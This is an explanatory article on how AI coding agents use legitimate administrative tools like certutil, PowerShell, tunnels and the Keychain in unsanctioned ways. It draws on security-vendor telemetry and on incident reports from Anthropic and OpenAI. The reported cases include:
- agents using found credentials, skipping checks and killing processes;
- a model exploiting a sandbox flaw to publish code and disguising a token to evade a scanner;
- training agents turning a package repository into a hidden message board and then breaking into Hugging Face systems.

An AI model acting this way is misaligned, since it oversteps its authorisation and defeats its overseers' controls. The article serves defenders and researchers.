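# How AI agents turn legitimate administrative tools to unsanctioned ends

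## Living off the land, and what changes when an AI agent uses the tools

In computer security, living off the land means reaching a goal with the legitimate tools already on a system instead of bringing in malware. For example, an intruder inside a company's network might start programs on other machines with the same software that the company's administrators use for that job. Security researchers have studied the practice for more than a decade as something that attackers do, but AI agents now use these tools too. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and call services over many steps. While trying to finish a routine task, an agent sometimes deletes data or uses a password without authorisation. The programs it runs are often ones an intruder would have picked, even though no attacker is directing it.

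### The term and the tools

In *Living Off the Land*, a talk at the American hacker conference DerbyCon in September 2013, Campbell and Graeber (2013) explained how to stay hidden in a Windows network. Both had worked on government red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission in order to test it. To avoid antivirus software that looked for their tools and administrators who looked for them, they used tools Microsoft already supplies. With built-in administration programs, a tester could record keystrokes, collect password data and move on to other machines "without introducing a single binary" (a compiled program file). The method did rely on PowerSploit, a collection of attack scripts that run in Windows' own PowerShell, so the idea included trusted programs running unvetted instructions from the beginning. The volunteers who maintain LOLBAS, a public catalogue of such tools,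 credit the two speakers with the phrase "living off the land" in the catalogue's introduction, *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*.

*Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand, gives several reasons why intruders use legitimate tools. The tools are already in place and trusted, their use blends into normal activity, and intruders don't have to develop their own. Defenders also find few of the usual traces, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file. Figures for how common the practice is come from firms that sell defences against it. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reports that CrowdStrike found it in six in ten of its detections in 2023. Bitdefender found it in 84%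 of major attacks. The two firms counted different things, but the practice is common by either measure.

PowerShell, which comes with Windows, is the best-known case. It is both a shell (the program that reads typed commands and runs them) and an interpreter (a program that runs whatever code it is given). Administrators use it to automate repetitive work, and investigators use it to reconstruct what happened on a machine after a break-in. Intruders use it too. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020), an entry kept up to date in the American non-profit's public list of attacker techniques, names well over a hundred groups, campaigns and pieces of software that have run code through it. NSA's *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), which the US National Security Agency issued with American, British and New Zealand partners, acknowledges that some defenders responded by disabling or removing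 PowerShell. It advises against this because parts of Windows stop working properly without PowerShell and defenders lose a tool they need. The agencies recommended removing only the obsolete version 2, restricting what PowerShell may do, and switching on its detailed logs, which are off by default.

A more obscure example is certutil, which Microsoft's *certutil* describes as a program for displaying, backing up and verifying certificates, the digital documents that computers use to prove their identity. LOLBAS's *Certutil.exe* records that it can also download a file from the internet and convert files to and from encoded text. Both abilities have innocent uses in handling certificates, but they can also help an attacker bring a disguised program onto a machine without setting off an alarm. MITRE's *certutil* (2017, since updated) lists 14 groups that have used it, and the attackers who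 set out to destroy data in Poland in 2025 used it to decode an archive.

Remote administration services are even harder to give up, because a company with thousands of computers cannot send someone to each one. PowerShell can run commands on remote machines, and Microsoft has enabled this by default in Windows Server since the 2012 R2 version, though the connecting account normally needs administrator rights on the remote machine. PsExec, a small Microsoft utility, does similar work. CISA's red teams keep finding security rules with overly broad exceptions for PsExec, which exist because administrators use it every day. Commercial remote management products can run commands on every computer in a network, including the servers that control logins, and they could not work with fewer privileges.

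Defenders can still remove or block some of these tools. CISA and its partners tell organisations to choose a small set of administrative tools, log them heavily, and block or raise an alert on the rest. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2017) likewise advises removing shells and interpreters that a machine does not need. Defenders must judge each use of the tools that have to stay.

### The catalogues and the official guidance

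LOLBAS is a catalogue for Windows. Its main maintainer presented it at DerbyCon in 2018, in a talk called *#LOLBins*, five years after Campbell and Graeber spoke at the same conference. The word "LOLBin", short for living-off-the-land binary, came out of a Twitter discussion and an online poll. To be listed, a file must be signed by Microsoft, have some "unexpected" function, and be useful to an attacker or a red team. LOLBAS excludes intended uses as uninteresting, unless they bypass application controls. GTFOBins is the counterpart for Unix-type systems and lists programs that can get a user past local security restrictions on misconfigured systems. Attackers and defenders can read both catalogues, and CISA refers defenders to them.

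MITRE's list, ATT&CK, has a wider scope. MITRE (2026) defines it as a knowledge base of "adversary tactics and techniques", built on observations of real attacks. A tactic is what the intruder is trying to achieve at some stage, such as running code, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, with 479 finer subdivisions, one of which is PowerShell. LOLBAS tags its entries with the matching ATT&CK numbers, so an analyst who sees certutil fetch a file can look up which technique that resembles and who has used it before. The analyst cannot look up whether this particular download was an attack, because MITRE writes ATT&CK's entries on the assumption that an adversary is involved.

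The 2024 guidance is mainly about that gap. An administrator's legitimate use gives a tool "trusted attributes", such as a valid digital signature, and these stay the same whoever runs it. CISA and its partners therefore ask defenders to record which tools each account normally uses, when, on which machines and in what order, and then to look for departures from this baseline. They admit that there is "no foolproof solution". CISA's red teams frequently use publicly known techniques of this kind against government and private networks, and the defenders rarely detect them. Many of those organisations had no baseline, and the agencies say that even the better-prepared ones struggle because the logs are enormous and contain few malicious events.

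### How an agent runs commands

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software that treats some of that text as requests to act. If a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, for example, the model writes a command to run the test. The software checks the command against any permission rules, runs it in the shell and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes its next command, perhaps to open the file where the error occurred. This cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

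Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, shows where checks can be placed in this cycle. Before a command runs, software can allow it, refuse it or ask a person, partly by consulting an allowlist of command patterns that run without asking and a denylist of patterns it always refuses. After the command runs, a scanner can search the output for planted instructions before the model reads it. The model receives a refusal in the same way as any other output, and usually then finds another way to reach the goal.

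An agent's commands usually run with the permissions of the person who started it. Agents "will have the full privilege of the human user", Zeki Turedi, a senior technologist at CrowdStrike, said in ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*. The agent can then delete anything the user can, and it can reach any credential (a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system) in the user's files. A sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and services a program can reach, reduces this access but takes upkeep. Anthropic says each new capability needs configuring, and a task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

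AI agents change the detection problem that CISA described. An intruder's choice to live off the land is a clue, but an agent does almost all its work, harmless or harmful, through the machine's shell and interpreters. Agents also make baselines less reliable. CISA's example of a typical business user "will never open a command prompt", but that stops being true once the user gives a task to an agent, and agents do set off intrusion alarms. CISA also expects automated systems to keep to predictable hours, machines and accounts. A nightly backup does, but an agent may not, because it composes new commands for each task. Defenders cannot always rely on identity either, since 68% of respondents in a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by ITPro could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity.

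Catalogues such as LOLBAS are also less helpful when an agent uses the tools. LOLBAS collects surprising functions of Windows programs, but much of the damage an agent can do comes from programs working exactly as their makers intended. For example, an agent might run a delete command on the wrong target, or when nobody had asked for a deletion.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to serve it but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will spread. It may assume that a shared resource is only for testing, or that another person's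 code branch is its own. The third is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or program output that divert the agent from the user's task to the outsider's. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. At the time of its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently see this in practice".

Most of this subject concerns overeager actions and honest mistakes, which need no attacker. The line between them is less clear than their definitions suggest. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. This was a mistake if the model was certain it had the right job, and overeager if it had doubts but went ahead anyway. The command would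 look the same in either case. Misalignment doesn't need an attacker either, so it remains a possible explanation unless the evidence rules it out.

Prompt injection is part of a different problem, in which criminals turn agents to their own use. CrowdStrike calls this "living off the AI land" and has reported intruders exploiting legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations, in some cases to generate malicious commands and steal data. Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, described a related possibility in which malicious software uses a language model already on the victim's computer to write the harmful code. Attackers can also bring their own agent. MITRE lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used Claude Code against the victim's servers. In all of these cases a person intended the harm, so the familiar language of attack and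 defence fits.

### "Unsanctioned" and "without intending harm"

An unsanctioned action is one that the user or operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) did not authorise, whatever the agent's reason. An overeager action is an unsanctioned action that the agent takes to try to help with the user's task. Both definitions depend on what counts as authorisation, which people rarely spell out. Someone who asks for a bug fix has surely agreed to let the agent read the code, but probably not to let it replace the database. Anthropic's automatic reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not cover deleting them in bulk. This strict rule is workable because the reviewer never checks file reads or edits within the project. If the rule applied to every step, almost all of an agent's work would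 be unsanctioned.

"Without intending harm" can mean only that no harmful aim appears in the model's instructions or in its recorded reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. This meaning is useful because someone can check it without having to trust what the model says about its intentions. Anthropic says of overeager behaviour that "there's no hostile reasoning", and that the action looks like sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user allowed.

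A clean record rules out some explanations for the harm better than others. The user's instructions show whether the user asked for it. To exclude prompt injection, an investigator also has to review everything the agent read during the task. Misalignment is the hardest to exclude because the evidence against it is largely the model's own account, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model might conceal its reasoning. Anthropic also withholds the agent's messages from the automatic reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. An investigator who has only a log of commands, without the agent's reasoning, cannot determine intent.

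The damage is the same whatever the agent's reason. An agent that erases a database by mistake destroys as much data as an intruder would, and anyone can use a password that an agent has copied to a public page. Anthropic concludes that the defence is the same for all four reasons, which is to block the action. A reviewer or a rule must then recognise the action before it runs, possibly from little more than the text of the command and the user's request.

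## What endpoint telemetry shows agents doing

Many company computers run rules that try to recognise dangerous actions from their traces. Security firms wrote these rules to catch intruders, and coding agents now trigger them. The evidence comes from endpoint telemetry, the records of processes, files and network connections that security software collects from computers. These records show which program started which, so an analyst can trace a command back through a shell to the agent that issued it. Several firms have published such findings since July 2026. All of them sell products that detect or sort this activity, so they benefit when customers worry about agents.

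### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, covers seven days of records from Windows computers that June. The British security firm's software compares what programs do with rules about how intruders behave. For this analysis, Sophos picked out the occasions when a rule matched the activity of a program that an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or OpenAI's Codex had started, directly or through other programs.

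The software's blocking rules stop an action, while its silent rules only record it. Silent rules suit behaviour that is worth tracking but also common in legitimate programs. Sophos sorted the rule matches by MITRE ATT&CK tactic. Of the blocking matches, 56.2% fell under credential access (attempts to get passwords and keys) and 28.8% under execution (running code). Of the silent matches, 38.5% fell under evasion (hiding from security software), 34.0% under command and control (an intruder's communication with a machine they have taken over), and 11.1% under execution.

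These labels describe an intruder's aims, but an agent can trigger them while doing harmless work. Sophos attributes the prominence of evasion and command and control to agents calling web services, starting many other programs and writing commands that resemble an attacker's. The percentages also depend on which behaviour Sophos chose to block. More than half of the blocking matches concerned credentials, but that figure doesn't measure how much of agents' activity involves them.

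Sophos counted unique machines, so a computer on which an agent trips the same rule a hundred times counts once, and one busy developer can't dominate the figures. However, Sophos gives only percentages, which may rest on very few computers. Its three largest blocking shares could come from as few as 73 machines, and its breakdown of the credential rules from as few as 47. The data also cover a single week, which is too short to show a trend, and Sophos calls them a "first-pass, short signal dump". It still writes that the trend is clear, though the change in normal activity is "not large yet".

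The credential rule triggered most often blocks programs that decrypt passwords and other secrets saved in a browser. In one case, it fired when Claude Code used the browser skill from GStack, a popular pack of extra skills for coding agents, and PowerShell decrypted protected browser data. Sophos considered the activity almost certainly benign, because the agent was automating a browser session, but still thought the rule should have fired.

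In another case, which is harder to explain as benign, Claude closed a series of browser processes, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the entries in Windows' own password store. The user had started the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. Sophos asks whether this was malicious but says only that it would be enough to get an analyst on a call.

Sophos also saw Cursor use PowerShell to try to write a script into the Windows startup folder, but a rule blocked the attempt. Programs in that folder run whenever the user logs in, so intruders use it to keep their access after a restart. The script's name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the contents and couldn't confirm what the script was for.

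### Codex and the Python installer

In the clearest example from the Sophos data, Codex was trying to download and run the installer for the Python programming language from Python's official website. It used certutil, the Windows certificate program that can also download files, and a rule blocked it. One second later it tried again with a different destination for the file, and the rule blocked that too. Ten minutes later it made several more attempts with certutil. Three seconds after the last of these, it switched to bitsadmin, another built-in Windows program that can download files, and a different rule blocked that. Sophos's timeline ends there and doesn't show whether Codex ever got the installer.

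Defenders used to take a switch to another tool after a block as a sign that a person was at the keyboard. When a step fails, a conventional script stops or repeats it unless its author foresaw the failure and wrote an alternative, whereas a human intruder thinks of another way to get the same file. Sophos writes that this kind of pivot "separates an active adversary from a dumb script", and that harmless agents now do it routinely. The pivot still shows that something is pursuing a goal on the machine, but it no longer suggests an intruder.

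The timeline doesn't establish that the agent knowingly worked around a security control. A blocked program can look to the agent much like one that failed for another reason, and Sophos doesn't report what message Codex received. Sophos says the agent used these tools "unprompted", but it published only the commands and their outcomes, not the user's request. During the ten-minute gap, Codex could have been trying something else, or the user could have come back and told it to carry on.

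Sophos was still right to block the downloads. Intruders commonly use certutil and bitsadmin to download programs, and the rule has to block a command before anyone can examine the task behind it. The genuine web address is better evidence of a harmless purpose than the choice of tool, but it doesn't show that the user wanted Python installed.

### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

The installer case involved one goal and took about ten minutes. Elastic, another security firm, reconstructed a longer sequence of events on a developer's Mac, most of them from 23 July 2026. Its analysts found the computer through two searches. One started from a web domain with a poor reputation that the machine had contacted, and the other from a group of alerts about program behaviour.

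The computer began setting off alerts on 20 July, when security software flagged tunneling and private-network programs as malicious. These programs have ordinary uses, so the alerts alone proved little. On 21 July a Python script contacted an analytics service, and on 22 July alerts about programs launched by an AI agent rose sharply. Elastic considered these events significant because of what happened afterward.

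On 23 July, Claude Code was running with options that reduce how many approvals it needs. A shell running under it kept requesting the login page at a public web address until the page responded. The shell then logged in with a username and password and fetched a summary that included spending. The address belonged to a free tunnel service. Such a service gives a program on a laptop a public web address and passes visitors' requests to it over a connection opened from the laptop, so outsiders can reach the program without anyone opening the firewall to incoming traffic.

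The same session opened a tunnel through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to a service on the laptop. It also installed LaunchAgents, background jobs that macOS can restart after a logout or reboot. Judging by their names and settings, these jobs kept a local dashboard and its tunnels running. One was a watchdog that ran every minute. The session then checked that the public address still worked and looked for related processes.

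Elastic leaves two explanations open. The developer may have been using the agent to manage a dashboard remotely, and the requests fit someone testing an application they had just put online. Or it may have been "something more serious", with someone using credentials to get into an exposed service. Repeated attempts to reach a web page can look like malware checking in with its controller. The Cyrillic status messages might also suggest a foreign attacker to an analyst, but they are just as natural for a developer who writes in a language that uses the script. Both developers and criminals use the tunnel services, so the services' poor reputation doesn't show which explanation is right.

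The records also fit an overeager action, for example if the developer asked for temporary access to the dashboard and the agent made it permanent without asking. Even if the developer wanted everything the agent did, anyone on the internet could now be able to try to log in to a private administration page.

For this reason, Elastic advises security teams not to close such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor is among the parent programs. Claude Code has a valid signature from Anthropic, but nobody there has vetted the commands the model writes on a customer's computer. Elastic recommends that analysts review the whole session, treat activity involving passwords, tunnels or persistent jobs as serious regardless of what started it, and record both readings when the evidence supports both.

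Elastic's shorter cases show why the parent program is a poor guide to whether a command is harmful or harmless. On one machine, Cursor tried to copy decrypted secrets out of the Keychain, the password store in macOS, apparently to find login tokens for a project-management service and for connections to other tools, but security software blocked it. On the Mac with the tunnel, a command that looked equally alarming read a login token from the Keychain, but the token was Claude Code's own, and the product's documentation describes this as expected behaviour.

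### Figures from Intezer and CrowdStrike

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives the best available figures on how often alerts about agents are serious, which selected cases can't show. Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells automated sorting of security alerts, and examined about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations. Only about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, related to AI. The monthly count of these alerts did show a trend, growing by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026.

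Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that had tripped a rule. Another 5.8% were unsafe uses that exposed the organisation without any known compromise. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, and none was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. The attacks Fishbein describes as genuine were mostly phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait.

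Some of the unsafe uses closely resemble what Sophos and Elastic saw. An AI code editor opened a tunnel from a user's computer to the public internet, using the user's own account with the tunnel service. Another agent needed a single login token and copied the whole Keychain into a temporary file to get it, briefly exposing every secret in it. In a third case, Cursor copied the memory of a running process, a well-known method of credential theft, probably while trying to fix a bug. Fishbein lists this case under real attacks but describes it as a likely attempt at troubleshooting, so the line between unsafe uses and real attacks is not entirely clear.

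Fishbein sorted alerts by the underlying activity and does not describe asking users what they had requested, so an alert classed as "noise" could still involve an action the user hadn't authorised. For example, the 94.1% could include alerts about an agent that installed unwanted software during legitimate development work. The figures are good evidence that alerts about agents rarely indicate an intrusion, but they can't establish how many of the agents' actions were unsanctioned.

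According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), detection leads that AI agents trigger are "now tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads". A lead is a signal that may deserve investigation. CrowdStrike's threat hunters and their automated systems handle more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Agents could therefore trigger a large number of leads even if there were very few attacks.

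It is unclear whether the 2.5 figure compares the growth or the number of detections triggered by agents and humans. In the press release for the report, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that agent-triggered leads "grew at 2.5x the rate" of human-triggered ones. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, a news article on the report, explains the figure as 2.5 signals from AI for every signal from a human. It also quotes Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on adversaries, as saying that agents have overtaken people as a source of detections, which supports reading the figure as a comparison of numbers. Meyers took the figure as a sign of how widely people use AI.

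CrowdStrike's ratio and Intezer's 0.43% aren't directly comparable because the firms counted different things. Intezer gives AI-related alerts as a share of all alerts, whereas CrowdStrike compares two sources of much rawer signals. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) also dates CrowdStrike's figure to the first quarter of the year, before the steepest growth in Intezer's data. Neither figure measures the share of agents that do something dangerous.

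### Tuning the rules for agents

Security teams now have to decide what to do with rules that mostly catch agents, and some of these decisions are easy. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application triggered a ransomware alert at several of Intezer's customers because installers change files in ways that match the rule. A team can verify the installer's signature and exempt it without losing much protection. Sophos had a rule, more than five years old, to detect PowerShell commands that attackers had disguised with a particular style of text formatting. It made the rule more precise because agents write commands in a similar style.

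A general exemption for agents would be far riskier. In Fishbein's data, it would remove about 69,000 harmless alerts, but also some 4,200 about real exposures, including the open tunnel and the copied Keychain. It would also help an intruder who hijacks an agent or installs their own, since the intruder's commands would run under the trusted program. Sophos therefore wants some rules to make allowance for known agents, but wants others to keep firing on actions that are risky whoever does them, such as decrypting browser passwords.

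Keeping every alert also burdens analysts. For the rules that AI activity triggers most often, Fishbein found that between 77% and 99% of the alerts were benign. Severity labels were little help. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict, because a developer's agent was setting up a shell. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically, sent 5.4% to a human analyst, and marked the rest for follow-up. Since 94.1% of the alerts were noise, at least 12% were harmless but not closed automatically. Analysts who have seen dozens of these may pay less attention to a serious one.

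Whether an alert is noise also depends on what the team is looking for. One rule in Fishbein's data detects ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to run a harmful command. Only 37% of its AI-related alerts were benign, a far lower share than for the other rules. The rule fired when users started agents with permission prompts switched off. A team hunting for ClickFix would dismiss these alerts because no web page had tricked anyone, but a team responsible for agents would want to see them, since any malicious code such an agent encounters can run without a person approving it. Fishbein names these launches as both the main risk and the largest source of false alarms.

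Looking at sequences of events may help when single events are ambiguous. No single rule covered everything that happened on the Mac in Elastic's case, and analysts understood it only after putting the events in order. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes a rule language that Cisco has released to detect AI agent attacks that emerge only across a series of harmless-looking actions. Rules about sequences will also need tuning. Codex's switch from certutil to bitsadmin was a suspicious sequence by the old standard, but its purpose was to install Python.

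Another option is to use the baselines that CISA recommends. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that many teams still struggle to establish them for agents, even though agents are the top priority in their spending plans for behavioural security. Fishbein suggests running agents in a sandbox such as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which also separates the agent's actions from the user's. On an ordinary laptop, the records attribute both to the user, who may not know what the agent did.

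### What the records leave out

Detection rules look for behaviour that resembles an attack, so they give a skewed picture of the harm agents can do. They are likely to flag an agent that decrypts a browser's passwords for a harmless purpose, but may miss one that deletes the wrong project folder with an ordinary command, because people delete folders all the time. Endpoint tools may also fail to record some activity at all. Chris Corde, chief product officer of the security firm SentinelOne, said in an interview that conventional endpoint tools can't see activity inside agent platforms (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). SentinelOne sells security for AI, so Corde has an interest in saying this.

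The published figures also don't show how many agents ran without any alert. If 100 computers each had one blocked action in a week, they would be half of the computers running agents if there were 200, but one in a thousand if there were 100,000. Sophos gives neither the number of computers with blocked actions nor the number running agents. The false-positive rate, the share of benign actions that a rule blocks, can't be calculated from the alerts alone either, because they leave out the benign actions that weren't blocked. Fishbein uses the term for a different quantity, the share of alerts that are benign. A rule could be wrong in 99% of its alerts and still block only a tiny fraction of agents' benign actions.

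Endpoint telemetry doesn't include the model's reasoning or, more importantly for judging an agent's conduct, the conversation. A process record may show that an agent read a credential, but not whether the user asked it to or whether it went looking for one after an error.

A user's conversation with an agent can add a lot to endpoint telemetry, as a case on a Linux computer in March and April 2026 shows. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a developer who was using Codex to build two web applications and complained to it about loud fans. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which made the fans quieter, but the noise was caused by a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for an intruder, and that program kept running. The developer later installed Huntress's security software, which began raising alerts on the already compromised machine.

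Some of those alerts came from Codex. It triggered one when it was only checking whether the developer's application was responding. It had chained several operations into one line, as attackers often do, and an intruder might run a similar check to find services on the machine. The developer also asked Codex to investigate and remove the suspected malware, so Codex ran more commands that looked suspicious. At least two groups of real intruders were on the same computer, stealing credentials and installing ways to return. Huntress had to separate the intruders' commands from the developer's troubleshooting.

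Its analysts did so partly by reading Codex's session and chat logs, which contained the developer's timestamped requests. Sophos and Elastic published no such logs for the installer or the tunnel.

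## Incident reports from the companies that run agents

A company that runs agents on its own systems can keep the users' requests and the models' reasoning, which endpoint telemetry leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI have published incidents from such records. These accounts explain why an agent did something far better than alerts do, but the companies wrote most of them themselves and chose which incidents to include.

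### Anthropic's log

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in their work, and the company keeps a log of agents' misbehaviour. It describes three of the logged incidents and attributes them all to overeagerness. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program's code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which usually change a database's structure, on a database in live use.

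It also describes several cases in more detail to illustrate what its automatic reviewer should block. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Deleting branches is a basic function of the software, and the user had asked for some tidying. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the agent didn't ask before doing something irreversible.

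In another case, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and it searched settings and configuration files for other tokens without asking permission. The agent was trying to finish its task, but a token that works may be meant for a different task. Anthropic could see that the login error had set off the search. Elastic saw Cursor do something similar with the macOS Keychain, but had to infer the purpose from the commands.

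A third agent tried to deploy software (put a new version into use), but a preliminary check failed. The agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Developers provide such options for people who understand why a check failed and have decided to go ahead anyway. The agent made that decision by itself, on infrastructure that other people might share.

Anthropic adapted these examples from its log, so the details may differ from what happened. It gives no dates and doesn't say how many entries the log has. To test the reviewer, it collected 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. It doesn't say how many sessions employees ran, so readers can't tell how often agents behave like this.

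Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of graphics processors during training jobs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

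The failed upload resembles Codex's attempts to download the Python installer, since both agents met an obstacle and turned to another ordinary tool for the same job. Codex's substitute was probably harmless, but Claude's would have made an internal report public. The billing case would be especially hard to catch with a rule about commands. Administrators routinely assign powerful roles, so the command is alarming only to someone who knows that the user asked for read-only access.

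Anthropic published these three cases in an announcement that the reviewer would become the default for many customers, so it had a reason to choose successes. The reviewer lets some dangerous actions through, but the announcement doesn't describe any cases of this inside the company.

### A public pull request

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal test, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions for submitting results and opened a public pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project, on GitHub.

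The conflict between the two sets of instructions may explain why the model chose GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and used that weakness to make the submission by opening a pull request, a routine action for programmers. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The spread of a better training method did no damage, but if the pull request had contained a confidential file, OpenAI could not have retrieved that either.

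In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token, so the model disguised the token. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Sophos couldn't establish whether Codex understood that a security rule had blocked its downloads, but OpenAI had this model's reasoning as well as its commands, so it could tell that the model understood it had been blocked.

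OpenAI paused internal use of the model, found that it was worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, but it gives no figures, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out. Anthropic listed a much larger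 action of the same kind among the incidents its reviewer prevented. OpenAI's safeguards also missed a case in which the model, without a good reason, connected to its user's other running machines and tried to reach those of other employees.

By 20 July, limited access to the model had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in that time. On the same day, its investigators concluded that agents from a separate set of tests had probably broken into another company's systems.

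### Notes in a package repository

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion to events in May, when OpenAI was training new research models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The agents worked in sandboxes, and many of them were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents.

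The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package repository, a store of ready-made software components. The repository ran on a commercial product called Artifactory and could itself reach the internet to fetch packages. Many of the agents shared the same credentials.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that traces how the agents began to use the repository for something else. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible, but the agent couldn't reach the files. It kept looking for a solution and tried to get them through the repository. The attempt failed but left a file there.

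On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database file that it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the repository asking for it. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the agent thought this probably wouldn't work. The next day, other agents began to find such notes. They added their own requests, and the repository gradually became a message board.

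OpenAI writes that the agents built and used this board "without exploiting a vulnerability". OpenAI had given them the credentials and told them to use the service. The credentials were meant for fetching packages, but they also allowed an agent to leave files. This is a clear example of an agent living off the land, because the tool worked normally and the login was genuine, but the use defeated the isolation that OpenAI was relying on. A rule against uploads might have prevented it, but someone would first have had to realize that agents could use a package store to talk to each other.

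Separately, between late May and July, the agents exploited security flaws in the repository, and later in Hugging Face's systems, to gain internet access, administrator rights and entry to production servers. The board made this easier. The agents that first reached the internet through the repository, on 26 May, relied partly on other agents' notes and then shared the method on the board. A reviewer who judged each upload separately would have found a small text file in a place where the agent had permission to put it.

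OpenAI blames four patterns among the agents: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. It believes the communication developed from training that let agents collaborate through an official tool. It also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run and sometimes earned rewards by doing so. These are OpenAI's interpretations, but the dated notes support the part about impossible tasks. The early agents turned to the repository after they failed to get a file they needed.

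### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The activity continued into June, and on 26 June some agents gained administrator rights over the repository.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a test called ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. ExploitGym measures whether a model can attack software, so its agents are supposed to behave like hackers. This may have made the alert seem less serious, although OpenAI doesn't give it as the reason.

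Late on 4 July, the agents used the repository so heavily that it went out of service. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrative control. They took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported a flaw to the maker of Artifactory on 6 July and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

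When OpenAI rebuilt the repository, it also accidentally erased the message board. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and other responders had come across it eight days earlier. OpenAI had treated the event as a break-in and repaired the damage. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

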